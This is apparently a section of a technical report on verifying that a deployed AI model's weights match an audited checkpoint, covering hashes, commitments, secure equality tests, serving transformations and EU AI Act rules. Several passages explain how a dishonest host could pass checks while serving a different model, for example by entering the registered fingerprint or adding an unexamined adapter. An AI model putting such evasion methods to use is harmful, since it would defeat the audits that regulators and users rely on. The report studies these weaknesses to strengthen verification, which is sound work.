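A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, divides the work. The program cuts the data into pieces, hashes each piece, then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. With four pieces whose hashes are h1 to h4:

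h12 = H(h1, h2), h34 = H(h3, h4), root = H(h12, h34).

Changing one bit of the third piece changes h3, then h34, then the root. Many processors can hash the pieces at the same time because no piece's hash depends on another's. The 2-terabyte model splits into 2,000 pieces of 1 gigabyte each. If 100 processor cores each hashed 2 gigabytes per second, they would finish in about 10 seconds, provided the storage could supply 200 gigabytes per second. The upper levels add only 1,999 very short hashes.

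For large models, Sharif proposes a tree with one piece per layer of the network. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a library that can already hash a file in shards as well as whole. The library's developers may later add hashing on GPUs or across several machines.

If two roots differ, the parties can also use the tree to find an altered piece. They compare the two hashes beneath each root and follow a branch that disagrees, reaching the piece after at most 11 steps. A developer can also show that one piece belongs to a registered checkpoint by supplying the piece and at most 11 hashes (352 bytes). All of this requires both sides to cut the data at the same places. They should also begin the input to each hash with a marker that distinguishes a piece of the model from a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off one as the other.

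### Whether the value needs to be secret

A secure equality test is useful only if the values need hiding. Short secrets usually do, because an outsider can guess them. For example, *Hashmarks* (2023) proposes that experts publish dangerous test questions together with hashes of the answers, so that a developer can confirm a correct answer only if they already have it. Since an outsider could try many answers, the experts use a deliberately slow hash function. They also include the question in the hash, so that guesses hashed for one question are no help with another.

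Weights are far too numerous to guess, so a developer can publish a plain hash without exposing them. But the hash permanently identifies the checkpoint, so anyone with a candidate copy can check whether it matches, even ten years later. Observers can also tell that two products share a checkpoint if their hashes match, and can tell what day the developer replaced the weights by when the hash changes.

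Most users would count that as an advantage. Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin (2023), in *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI*, suggest that providers attach a hash of the weights to each execution of a model, so that users can tell whether they are getting the same model over time. They add that this works well when users can trust the provider to report the hash faithfully. A developer that doesn't want to be tracked can instead publish a commitment made with a fresh random string each time, so that nobody can link one commitment to the next. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a hypothetical agreement between rival states under which developers would give at least one independent body commitments to all their checkpoints, without revealing the checkpoints themselves.

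An ordinary secure equality test hides each party's value from the other only if the values differ, and in an audit everyone expects them to be the same. When the test reports a match, each party knows the other's value, because it is the same as its own. *Double Blind Comparisons using Groups with Infeasible Inversion* (2011) treats this as a reason to look for a different tool. In its scheme, a central authority gives each party an encrypted secret that the party can't read, and the two can find out whether their secrets agree only by cooperating. The scheme needs a special kind of group in which nobody can practically undo a multiplication, and in 2011 it was an open question whether such groups exist.

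### When the developer holds both copies

How much the remaining secrecy matters depends on who has the weights. Often only the developer has them. It commits to the audited checkpoint, later commits to the deployed one, and claims that the two are equal. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes an audit system built on such commitments. The developer publishes commitments to its training data and weights, with a zero-knowledge proof that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can then request any calculation on the model or data, and the developer returns the result with a proof that it is correct.

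There is no second party with a secret here, so a two-party test has no role. The developer has to prove that two commitments hide the same value. Commitments made with a hash function are awkward for this because hashing destroys any simple relation between the inputs. A Pedersen commitment preserves one. It has the form

C = g^m · h^r,

where m is the fingerprint of the checkpoint and r is random. The numbers g and h belong to a group in which discrete logarithms are hard, and nobody knows which power of h equals g. (The blinded values in the socialist millionaires' protocol have the same form.) Suppose the developer has published C1 = g^m · h^r1 for the audited checkpoint and C2 = g^m · h^r2 for the deployed one. Dividing them cancels the fingerprint:

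C1/C2 = h^(r1−r2).

The developer then gives a Schnorr proof that it knows the exponent r1 − r2. The checker learns nothing about the fingerprints except that they agree.

This example uses the earlier small group, with remainders modulo 23 and g = 2, and sets h = 3 and m = 7. With r1 = 5, the first commitment is 2^7 · 3^5 ≡ 13 · 13 ≡ 8. With r2 = 2, the second is 2^7 · 3^2 ≡ 13 · 9 ≡ 2. Their ratio is 4, which matches 3^(5−2) = 27 ≡ 4.

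If the deployed checkpoint had the fingerprint 4 instead, the second commitment would be 2^4 · 3^2 = 144, which leaves 6, and the ratio would be 9. Unfortunately, 9 is a power of 3 as well. Every member of such a group is some power of h, so it would be useless to prove merely that an exponent exists. The developer has to know it. In a group this small, a cheat can find it by trial. In a large one, anyone who knew an exponent e for a mismatched pair, with fingerprints m and m′, could rearrange

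g^(m−m′) · h^(r1−r2) = h^e

and find that g is h raised to the power (e − r1 + r2)/(m − m′), taken modulo the size of the group. That is the number that nobody is supposed to know. Here e = 2 gives an exponent of −1/3, which is 7 modulo 11, and 3^7 does leave 2. For the same reason the developer mustn't choose g and h itself. The parties can derive them by hashing a public phrase.

A checker who asks only for this proof can still be fooled. Anyone, even a reseller with no model, can multiply a published C1 by h^5 to make a new commitment to the same fingerprint without knowing the fingerprint, and can then truthfully prove that the two commitments match. The checker should therefore also demand a proof that the other side knows the m and r inside one of the commitments. A quantum computer would create a different problem by letting the developer open an old commitment to a new value. It still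 could not extract m from C, because every possible m has some r that gives the same C.

On its own, the equality proof has limited use. A developer who doesn't mind others being able to link its two commitments could point to the old one again instead of proving equality. The proof becomes useful if something other than the developer's word connects the second commitment to the machines that serve users.

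### When someone else holds a copy

Suppose an escrow agent keeps the audited checkpoint and a cloud host runs the service. In the simplest arrangement, each hashes its own file, the agent sends its hash to the host, and the host reports whether the two match. If the agent doesn't want its hash to circulate, or the host doesn't want to reveal what it has loaded when the hashes differ, they can run the socialist millionaires' protocol, which takes a second or two of computing time. The choice matters little because both organisations already handle the weights and have contracts that require confidentiality.

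The case for a secure test is stronger when two rivals each hold a model that they won't describe to the other. For example, two banks might each have paid the same supplier for an exclusive model and suspect that they bought the same file. They are in the same position as the two managers with an anonymous complaint. Both banks want the truth and would gain little by lying, but neither wants to give the other a permanent identifier for its model.

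The test is much less useful when one side wants to hide a match. If a company suspects a competitor of running a stolen copy of its model, the competitor can change the last bit of one weight, which has no practical effect on the model's answers, and then honestly report a hash that doesn't match. An exact match can support a claim that two models are the same, but a mismatch is very weak evidence that they have different origins. In an audit, by contrast, the host wants a match.

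No published work appears to use the socialist millionaires' protocol on model weights. The closest proposals compare plain hashes or use commitments. This is probably because the parties who care most about whether the weights match either are allowed to see the hash or have no second copy to compare.

### The right value for the wrong model

If both parties are honest and each hashes the weights it really uses, a match is nearly conclusive evidence that the weights are the same. The audit's conclusions then carry over to the deployed model, along with any mistakes in them. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) attacked cryptographic schemes that certify a model's accuracy or fairness on a fixed set of audit data. By carefully choosing the training data, they produced a model with over 99% accuracy on the audit set and less than 30%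 on fresh examples of the same kind. Because the weights never changed between the audit and deployment, an equality test would have correctly reported a match, but users would still have been misled about the model's accuracy.

A dishonest host presents a more basic problem. The argument has four steps:

1. A secure equality test guarantees a correct answer for the values x and y that the parties enter.
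2. The test doesn't control which values they enter.
3. A dishonest host can know the fingerprint of the registered checkpoint while serving a different model.
4. The host can therefore enter that fingerprint and obtain a match.

The mathematics of the protocol establishes the first step. The second is subject to the limit that Yao identified in 1982, which follows from how cryptographers define security. They call a protocol secure if a cheat can achieve no more with it than in an ideal world where everyone gives their inputs to a trustworthy referee, but even there a cheat can give the referee a false input. Zhang, Blanton and Bayatbabolghani (2017), in *Enforcing Input Correctness via Certification in Garbled Circuit Evaluation*, call this the largest limitation of the standard definitions, which offer "no guarantees with respect to inputs".

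Newer systems have the same limit. Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, present a chip design for running a model on private data when one of the two computers may be malicious. Their design blocks eight of the ten attacks they list. It doesn't prevent denial of service, and they explicitly permit input substitution, since a party that supplies the weights may choose any weights.

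The third step depends on the facts but will usually hold. The developer computed the registered fingerprint. A cloud host that once received the checkpoint could have computed it too, and anyone could read it from a public registry. The fingerprint is 32 bytes long, so a host can keep it after deleting the weights. In the toy model, a host serving w = 0.49 enters the hash of 0.5. All its zero-knowledge proofs pass, because they show only that the host knows the value it entered.

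A match therefore proves that the host has the registered value, but not that it still has the file from which the value was computed. An auditor or escrow agent with its own copy of the file can check this by sending the host a fresh random number n. Both sides then compute H(n, w), the hash of n followed by the full weights w, and compare the results. The host can't compute the answer in advance because it doesn't know n. The random number has to come first because SHA-256 processes its input from front to back. With H(w, n), a host could save the function's internal state after the last weight, delete the weights, and add n whenever the auditor asked. In a Merkle tree, n has to go into the hash of every piece.

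This stronger test shows that the host had access to a full copy of the registered checkpoint at the time of the test. The copy may be on a disk that the host never uses to answer users' requests, and 2 terabytes of disk space costs very little compared with the chips needed to serve a large model.

### Certified inputs

One remedy is to restrict what a party may enter. Zhang and colleagues have a certification authority sign each party's data beforehand, and the computation accepts only signed values. In their example, a laboratory sequences a person's genome and certifies the result for later use. Their method checks one signature in the ordinary way and adds some fast hashing, but the authority has to do extra work for every computation in which the certificate will be used. Checking the signature inside the encrypted circuit instead would take more than 40 million logical gates for a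 common type of signature with a 1,024-bit key, which is short by current standards. Dutta, Ganesh and colleagues (2022) add signed inputs to a different family of secure computations, in which the parties split their data into random-looking shares.

Certification stops a party from inventing a value. It doesn't help much in the audit case, because a dishonest host would enter the registered fingerprint, which the registry has already signed. Certification works in the genome example because the laboratory took the sample from the person in question. An equivalent certificate for a deployed model would have to come from someone who measured the weights on the serving machines, and that person could report the hash directly.

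Xue and colleagues describe such a measurement. The client or an independent authority approves a commitment to the exact bytes of the weights, in the compressed form that the machine will use. A protected loader, which the host can't alter, hashes the bytes as it loads them and stops if they don't match the commitment. The loader has to use the same bytes that it hashed, or the host could have it hash one set and then swap in another before the computation begins. The design assumes that the protected hardware resists tampering, and Xue and colleagues exclude physical attacks. The full design is slow because it keeps the data secret from both computers. A single query to BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, takes 3.83 seconds in their performance model. An audit could use the checked loader without the rest of the design.

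### Surprise tests

Frequent surprise tests help a regulator catch a cheating host when each test has some chance of exposing the fraud. But a host that keeps the registered fingerprint in a file can pass at any time, so a thousand surprise tests are no more likely to catch it than one.

Surprise does help if the auditor chooses something that the host has already done. *if you can't trust then verify* describes a data centre in which the verifier picks outputs to audit, thousands of times a day. The operator has already logged each output under a hash. It must then supply everything needed to reproduce the calculation, including the weights, to a sealed computer inside the data centre. If a host uses a substitute model for a share f of its outputs and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of auditing at least one false output is

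1 − (1 − f)^n.

With f = 1% and n = 300, that is about 95%. However, the verifier is now recomputing outputs instead of running an equality test on a stored value, and this works only if the same calculation gives the same result twice.

Repeated equality tests have one good use. An honest host that recomputes the fingerprint from its live servers each time will notice if a technician has loaded the wrong checkpoint or an intruder has altered the deployed model.

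### Legal penalties

The law can also give a host a reason to enter the true value. A regulator could require the host to sign a statement that the fingerprint came from the weights loaded on named machines at a stated time. A false input would then be a false statement on record, which an employee or a court could later check against the server logs. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective for checking many claims about AI models, and note strong precedents for both.

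How well this deters a host from lying depends on the chance of getting caught. If swapping in a cheaper model saves a host $10 million and the penalty is $100 million, a host that cares only about money will stay honest when it thinks the chance of discovery is above 10%. The equality test doesn't raise that chance, because a lying host passes it. Only a leak, an inspection or a different technical check could expose the lie.

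Penalties for failing the test would make matters worse. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a failed hash check doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray or a fault in the checking software. A cheat can therefore blame a malfunction, and a verifier who treats every fault as a violation will soon wreck the agreement. The problem is worse with equality tests, because dishonest hosts can always enter the registered value. Most mismatches will therefore come from honest hosts that measured their servers and found a mistake. A fine for every mismatch would encourage hosts to copy the fingerprint from the registry instead of measuring. Regulators would do better to treat a prompt report of a mismatch as a point in the host's favour.

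### When only the developer has the weights

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a public trust that would license training data to AI companies in return for a share of the revenue. The trust would need to know that a company had trained its model only on licensed data and had deployed that same model. Otherwise, a company could pass the inspection, train the model further on data it had gathered itself, and sell the result.

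Their answer depends on who else is involved. If a cloud company runs the model and the trust has confidence in that company, the trust sends it the hash of the verified weights. The company checks the weights that the developer asks it to run against this hash. If they differ, it refuses to deploy them and tells the trust, which starts regulatory action. A plain hash is enough here because the company doing the comparison also controls the machines and has no reason to lie.

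If the developer uses its own hardware but the trust has access to the weights, Chan and colleagues suggest sending the deployed model a secret set of unusual prompts and comparing the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Developers sometimes add noise or hidden marks to their outputs to discourage copying, which would distort the comparison, but Chan and colleagues think the trust could reasonably ask the developer how it does this.

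If only the developer has the weights, they conclude that there "seems to be little the data trust can do", and call this a limitation of their proposal. A secure equality test wouldn't have changed that conclusion, because the developer could commit to the verified checkpoint and prove that a second commitment matched it while its servers ran something else. The trust would still lack evidence of what the servers computed, which a cloud company or a set of test prompts provides in the other two situations.

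The conclusion is too pessimistic if the witness doesn't have to be a person or a company. In the same year, Jain and colleagues pointed to zero-knowledge proofs that a given model produced a given output, though these were slow for large models. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) separates two uses of such proofs. Supporting a benchmark result in a scientific paper only requires proof that a model with that performance exists. Customers of a live service also need to know that the same model is answering them, so the paper adds a check of the weights' hash each time the model runs. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) makes the same distinction for companies that pay a provider to customise a model. The hash identifies the weights, and a separate check must show that each output came from those weights and the customer's input.

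Scher and Thiergart propose linking the evaluated model to the deployed one by using protected chips to show that the same code and weights ran in both settings. In 2024 they expected minimal versions of this to be available soon, but doubted that existing AI chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Any method of linking the two models must fingerprint the weights that the servers actually use, whose bytes often differ from those the auditor saw.

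## Changes made for serving that break the equality of weights

Operators rarely serve a checkpoint in the form the auditor received. They convert, compress and rearrange the weights to suit their chips, which can change every byte of the file without a noticeable effect for users. An equality test then reports a mismatch even though both parties are honest. Other changes alter the model's answers but not the weight file, so the test still reports a match.

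### What operators change

The largest models don't fit on one chip, so operators cut each matrix into slices and spread them over several chips. Each chip computes a partial sum, and the chips then add these sums together. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that computers round as they add, so the same numbers can give slightly different totals when added in a different order.

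Only some format conversions lose information. Of two common 16-bit formats, bfloat16 covers a wider range of numbers and float16 is more precise. Converting either to 32 bits loses nothing. Converting float16 to bfloat16 drops three bits of precision from each weight, and converting bfloat16 to float16 turns the smallest weights into zero.

Quantization loses more information. With a scale of 0.1, a program can store the weights 0.70, 0.33 and −0.12 as the whole numbers 7, 3 and −1, which fit in 4 bits each. The chip multiplies them by the scale to get 0.7, 0.3 and −0.1. A weight of 0.34 would also have become 3, so two different checkpoints can produce the same quantized file.

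*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of a small public model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 500 prompts per test. On a general-knowledge exam, the 16-bit version scored 58.9%, while three runs of the 4-bit version on different machines scored between 48.6% and 52.6%. The two versions gave toxic replies about equally often. The 4-bit version also had a different context size (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so quantization may not account for the whole gap in exam scores.

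An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model for some purpose. The most common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one:

W′ = W + BA.

A typical adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as the matrix. The operator can add BA to W once and save the result, which changes the weight file. Or it can keep the adapter in a separate file and add its effect while the model runs. In that case, a test that covers only the main weights misses the adapter. If a host leaves the toy model's file at w = 0.5 and loads an adapter of −0.01, the file still matches the registered checkpoint, but users get a model with w = 0.49.

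Operators also do some multiplication in advance. If a model multiplies its intermediate values by learned scaling factors and then by a matrix, the software can fold the factors into the matrix and save a step. Before rounding, some quantization methods multiply one matrix by a rotation and the next by the rotation's inverse, so that the two cancel. A rotated matrix has fewer extreme values, so it loses less precision when rounded. Folding and rotation change almost every stored number, but not the function the model computes.

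Speculative decoding uses a second, smaller model to propose several tokens, typically two to eight according to Gond and colleagues. The main model then checks them all at once, which is faster than producing them one by one. If the checking rule is exact, answers follow the same probabilities as they would with the main model alone. An operator can loosen the rule to save more time, but this changes the probabilities.

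While it answers, a model also keeps intermediate results for all earlier tokens in an attention cache. Operators compress this cache by storing it with fewer bits or by dropping old entries, which can make the model lose details in long documents.

The remaining changes are made outside the model. A system prompt is a hidden instruction that the operator puts before the user's text. Filters block certain requests or answers. A router sends each request to one of several models, perhaps choosing one that is cheaper to run for easy questions.

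The table compares each change with serving the audited checkpoint as it stands.

| Change | Stored weights | Computation | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting across chips | same numbers, often in different files | same sums in another order | nearly the same |
| Conversion to a wider format | different | same, if the arithmetic keeps its precision | same |
| Conversion to a narrower format | different | slightly different | nearly the same |
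| Quantization | different | different | usually close, worse on some tasks |
| Merging an audited adapter | different | same apart from rounding | nearly the same |
| Adding a new, separate adapter | same for the main file | different | can differ greatly |
| Folding or rotating matrices | different | same function apart from rounding | nearly the same |
| Speculative decoding | same, plus a second model | different steps | same probabilities if the rule is exact |
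| Compressed attention cache | same | different | usually close, less so for long inputs |
| System prompt | same | same function, different input | can differ greatly |
| Filters | same | same inside the model | some requests or answers blocked |
| Router | same for each model | depends on the model chosen | can differ greatly |
| Sampling settings | same | same probabilities, different picks | more or less random |

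A test on stored weights would therefore fail a host that had folded its matrices, a change no user could detect, but pass a host that had added an adapter, rewritten the system prompt or sent most requests to another model. Any of these last three changes could make the audit irrelevant.

### Two neurons that swap places

Even a model with two neurons can have the same function and a different hash. Each neuron multiplies the input x by an incoming weight and replaces a negative result with zero. The model multiplies each neuron's result by an outgoing weight and adds the two. If the incoming weights are 1 and −2 and the outgoing weights are 3 and 0.5, the model computes

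y = 3 · max(0, x) + 0.5 · max(0, −2x).

An input of 2 gives 6, and an input of −1 gives 1.

If the operator swaps the neurons, the incoming weights become −2 and 1 and the outgoing weights become 0.5 and 3. The model adds the same two terms in the opposite order, so y is the same for every input. But the weights in the file, written as 16-bit numbers in hexadecimal, change from 3C00 C000 4200 3800 to C000 3C00 3800 4200, so the two files have unrelated hashes. An operator might have an honest reason to do this, since some quantization tools reorder a model's weights to reduce rounding errors.

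A hash that ignored the order of the numbers would be unsafe. If a host swaps the incoming weights but not the outgoing ones, the file still contains the same four numbers, but an input of 2 gives 1 instead of 6. A registry also can't list the hash of every harmless order. One layer of LLaMA-2 7B, a public model from Meta, has 11,008 such neurons, and the number of ways to arrange them has nearly 40,000 digits.

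The parties could instead sort the neurons before hashing and move each outgoing weight along with its incoming one. Both files would then start with the −2 neuron and have the same hash. But sorting doesn't undo other harmless changes. An operator can double the first neuron's incoming weight to 2 and halve its outgoing weight to 1.5 without changing y. Thakur and Khoury (2026) point out in *Training Leaves Traces* that this rescaling works for neurons that cut off at zero, but not for the smoother kind in GPT-2. A standard form would need a separate rule for each such change, and no rule could cover quantization, because it alters the function itself.

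### Registering the transformation

The main repair is to record how the operator got from one file to the other. This record, a registered derivation, contains four things:

- the hash of the registered checkpoint
- the hash of the program that transformed it
- the program's settings and the hashes of any other files it used
- the hash of the output

A checker who holds the checkpoint runs the program and confirms that the output has the recorded hash. That hash becomes an approved fingerprint, and the parties can compare it with the host's weights using an ordinary equality test. For the two-neuron model, the program only has to swap the neurons.

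The program must give the same output every time. In the quantization example, a weight of 0.25 falls halfway between 2 and 3 after scaling. One program might round it up to 3 and another to the nearest even number, 2, so the record must specify the rounding rule and the software version. If the program also runs the model on sample text to choose its scales, as many do, the record must include the hash of that text and any random seed.

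Operators usually change the weights in several steps, such as folding, then rotating, then quantizing. Each step can have its own record, and the output hash of one step is the input hash of the next. A company that serves its model on several kinds of chip, as Anthropic does, may need a separate chain of records for each.

Somebody also has to read the program, because it could ignore the checkpoint and write out a different model, or add an unexamined adapter, and all the hashes would still be correct. A registry should prefer short, public programs that use no data apart from the checkpoint and the listed files.

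If no outsider may hold the checkpoint, protected hardware can run the program and sign the hashes of its input and output, as Schnabl and colleagues do for quantization. Their protected machine had too little memory for the full model, so they audited the 4-bit version. They suggest that a provider could deploy the full model and present the audit as a valid approximation. But the full model scored higher on their exam, so if the exam had measured a dangerous skill, the audit would have understated the risk. A derivation record shows where a set of weights came from, but an auditor still has to test the version users will get, or at least repeat a sample of the tests on it.

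### A manifest for everything else

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, extends the record beyond the weights. His example is a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals. The agency signs a manifest with the hashes of the approved model, scoring rubric, prompt template and serving software. When it adopts the policy, it puts the manifest in a public log so it can't later change its account of what it approved. Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep the manifest, because an agency that keeps its own has a conflict of interest. He also stresses that a match doesn't show whether the approved model is fair or good at judging science.

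For a commercial AI service, the manifest would need to cover the approved derivations, all adapters and draft models, the system prompt, the sampling and cache settings, the filters, and the router's rules along with every model it can choose. Each item should have its own hash, so that a mismatch shows what changed.

Some items are awkward to hash. System prompts often include the date or the user's name, so the manifest should cover the template and list the parts that vary. Settings are easy to guess from a plain hash, so a company that wants to keep them secret should publish commitments instead. Routers are even harder to cover, because the manifest can list the audited model as one of five that the router uses, but only evidence about individual requests can show what share of them it answered.

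Operators also change prompts and filters much more often than weights, sometimes to block an attack they discovered the same day. If every change needed approval, urgent fixes would have to wait, or the registry would start approving changes without reviewing them. The manifest could instead set limits, such as a temperature between 0 and 1, and the operator could log any changes within those limits.

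### Accepting near matches

Registered derivations require paperwork for every change. Accepting any model close enough to the registered one would be more convenient, but a small edit can change behaviour greatly, repeated probing can leak information, and the test may need more resources for larger models.

A small edit to the last matrix in a language model can have a large effect. This matrix has a row for every token, which the model uses to compute how likely that token is to come next. If somebody swaps the rows for "yes" and "no", the model will write "no" where it would have written "yes". In LLaMA-2 7B, each row has 4,096 numbers, so the swap changes 8,192 weights, or about one in 850,000.

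The simplest near-match test compares the leaves of two Merkle trees, which are the hashes of each model's pieces. Suppose a registry accepts a model if at least 99.9% of its 2,000 pieces match. The edited rows will usually lie in one or two pieces, so the edited model passes. A quantized model fails because all its pieces have changed. The comparison is more useful for locating a change than for deciding whether to accept a model. If it shows that an operator has altered only the last layer, for example, the auditor can decide what to retest.

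Publishing the leaves reveals more than publishing the root, since anyone can guess and check the contents of a very small piece. The parties can avoid this by running a secure equality test on each pair of pieces. With the socialist millionaires' protocol, they would exchange about 8 megabytes over 2,000 tests. The amount of hashing grows with the size of the model, but each party has to do it anyway to compute the root.

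A second kind of test measures the distance between the two sets of weights:

D = Σ(wᵢ − w′ᵢ)².

The parties want to learn only whether D is below some threshold. Expanding the square gives

D = Σwᵢ² + Σw′ᵢ² − 2Σwᵢw′ᵢ.

Each party can compute its own sum of squares. They need secure computation for the last term and for comparing D with the threshold. The comparison is a version of Yao's millionaires' problem.

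In a standard method for computing the last term, each party sends a disguised copy of all its weights. At 8 bytes per number, two models with a trillion weights each would require 16 terabytes of traffic, compared with about 4 kilobytes for an equality test on two hashes. The parties can avoid most of this traffic by estimating D instead. They agree on a random plus or minus sign for each weight, and each party adds up its own weights with those signs. On average, the squared difference between the two totals equals D. For example, if the models differ in only two weights, by 0.1 and −0.1, then D is 0.02. The squared difference is 0 if those two weights get the same sign and 0.04 if they get opposite signs, so the average is 0.02.

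With 1,000 sets of signs, the estimate is typically within about 5% of D, and each party has only 1,000 totals to compare. The parties must commit to their weights before drawing the signs, because otherwise a dishonest party could choose edits that cancel out.

The overhead is therefore manageable, but a distance threshold still can't separate small edits from quantization. Suppose the weights are all roughly the same size, with the largest in each row about four times the typical one. Quantizing the model to 8 bits then changes the weights by about 0.9% of their overall size (the square root of Σwᵢ²), and quantizing to 4 bits changes them by about 16%. Swapping "yes" and "no" changes them by only 0.15%, so any threshold loose enough to accept 8-bit quantization would also accept the swap. The test could also reject an equivalent model, because reordering the neurons changes the weights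 substantially without changing the model's function.

A distance test also leaks more than an equality test when a party repeats it. Suppose a host has a single weight, 0.49, and the test accepts anything within 0.1. A registry enters 0.5 and gets a match. It then uses binary search on larger values to find that the accepted range ends at 0.59, and subtracts 0.1 to get the host's weight. Finding the weight to three decimal places takes about ten runs, whereas an equality test could need a thousand.

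Each run reveals at most one bit, so nobody could extract billions of weights through repeated runs, but a small adapter would be more exposed. The parties can prevent this kind of search by committing to their inputs once and reusing them in every run.

### Testing for common ancestry

Thakur and Khoury's August 2026 method tests whether two models descend from the same weights. It compares what they call centered residual signatures, which stay the same under harmless rearrangements of neurons.

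A language model is a stack of blocks, each of which adds a correction to the values passing through it. In the simplest case, a block has a matrix of incoming weights, W_in, and a matrix of outgoing weights, W_out. The method multiplies them:

M = W_out · W_in.

For the two-neuron model, M is 3 · 1 + 0.5 · (−2) = 2. Swapping the neurons gives 0.5 · (−2) + 3 · 1, which is also 2. Doubling the first neuron's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight also leaves M unchanged, since 1.5 · 2 + 0.5 · (−2) = 2.

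In a real model, M is a large square matrix. Training tends to produce a similar pattern along its diagonal even in unrelated models, so the method subtracts the average of the diagonal from each diagonal entry and compares what remains. Suppose M has the rows (3, 1) and (0, 1). Its diagonal averages 2, and subtracting that from each diagonal entry leaves (1, 1) and (0, −1). A fine-tuned copy with the rows (2.9, 1.2) and (0.1, 1.1) leaves (0.9, 1.2) and (0.1, −0.9).

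To score the pair, the method multiplies corresponding entries of the two remainders, adds the products, and divides the sum by both remainders' lengths. Here that gives 3.0/(1.73 · 1.75), or about 0.99. Identical remainders score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0 when the matrices are large.

The final score is the average over all blocks. Two models count as related if their score is higher than the first model's score against each of a group of independently trained models.

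Thakur and Khoury tested the method on language models with about 30 million weights. Quantized copies scored 0.999, copies with a merged adapter averaged 0.998, and fine-tuned copies averaged 0.980. Copies with 30 to 70% of their weights removed averaged 0.937. Independently trained models and models trained from scratch to imitate another model's outputs scored at most 0.004.

These results are useful for settling disputes about copying. A company that runs a stolen model can defeat a hash by changing one bit, but it would have to do much more to lower this score. In an experiment on small networks, lowering the score to the threshold reduced performance by 1.5%, and getting it reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%.

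The scores don't distinguish models well enough for an audit. LLaMA-2 7B and its chat version, which Meta trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, score 0.995. An operator could have the chat version audited, serve the original, and get a nearly perfect score. Raising the threshold would exclude legitimate changes, because one of the small models with weights removed scored only 0.855. Swapping the rows for "yes" and "no" in the last matrix wouldn't affect the score, because that matrix isn't part of any block.

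Some honest changes could also make a true copy look unrelated. The score is not preserved if an operator rotates the values that pass between blocks. Thakur and Khoury don't expect this to matter for widely used models, because rotating a model with learned scaling factors would change its function. But an operator can first fold those factors into the next matrix, as some quantization tools do, and then rotate without changing the function. The resulting model should score close to zero.

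The method requires fairly little computation. For LLaMA-2 7B it takes roughly 6 trillion multiplications per model, which a modern AI chip can do in a few hundredths of a second, though larger models need more. Privacy is a bigger obstacle, because the method needs both sets of weights in one place. A sealed computer could hold them and release only the score, but a party allowed to submit a series of altered models could gradually learn about the other party's weights.

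### When the law requires a fresh assessment

Under EU law, whether a changed model needs a new assessment depends on risk, not on whether its bits match the original's. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, but following it doesn't create a legal presumption that they do.

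The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies to models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Under this chapter, one model can have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. Before release, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a report, which has to describe the versions on offer and include the system prompt (full text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*).

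The developer must update this report if it has reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Such reasons include material changes from further training, access to more tools, or more computation when answering. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the changed model, although it can reuse any earlier work that still applies. Giving the model a web browser could therefore require a full assessment even though it changes no weights, while converting every weight to a wider format would require neither an update nor an assessment, even though it changes the whole file.

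The code also has its own near-match test, for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. For each risk, the new model has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- The developer knows of no other difference, for example in safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

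A model that meets the conditions for every risk is exempt from some duties, including the six-monthly updates that the code otherwise requires for a developer's most capable models. A quantized version would often qualify, since it tends to score slightly lower. If the benchmarks measured only ability, a version that no longer refused dangerous requests might also meet the second condition. It should fail the third, but that depends on the developer knowing about the difference and reporting it.

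Different rules apply when another company modifies the model. That company may become the provider of a new model if it makes a "significant change" to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that regulators judge this case by case, but generally presume such a change if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says it expects most fine-tuning to fall below that level. Compute is easier to measure than behaviour but is a poor guide to it, because a small adapter that removed a model's safeguards would use far less than a third of the original compute.

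The code's transparency chapter requires developers to update their documentation for new versions and to keep the old documentation until ten years after the model's release, according to an unofficial copy (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*). Developers could easily include derivation records and manifests in this documentation.

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. After a postponement in 2026, these rules apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act's *Article 43* will require a new assessment after any "substantial modification". *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example, so new serving software could require a new assessment even if the weights stayed the same.

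The recital makes an exception for systems that keep learning after release, if the developer specified the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them. A registered derivation works similarly. An auditor can approve a quantization program before the operator runs it, but someone still has to show that the servers load its output.

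## Having hardware report which weights are running

Some chips can measure the software loaded on them and sign the result with a key that the machine's owner can't access. An auditor could then learn which weights a server is using without relying on the host's word.

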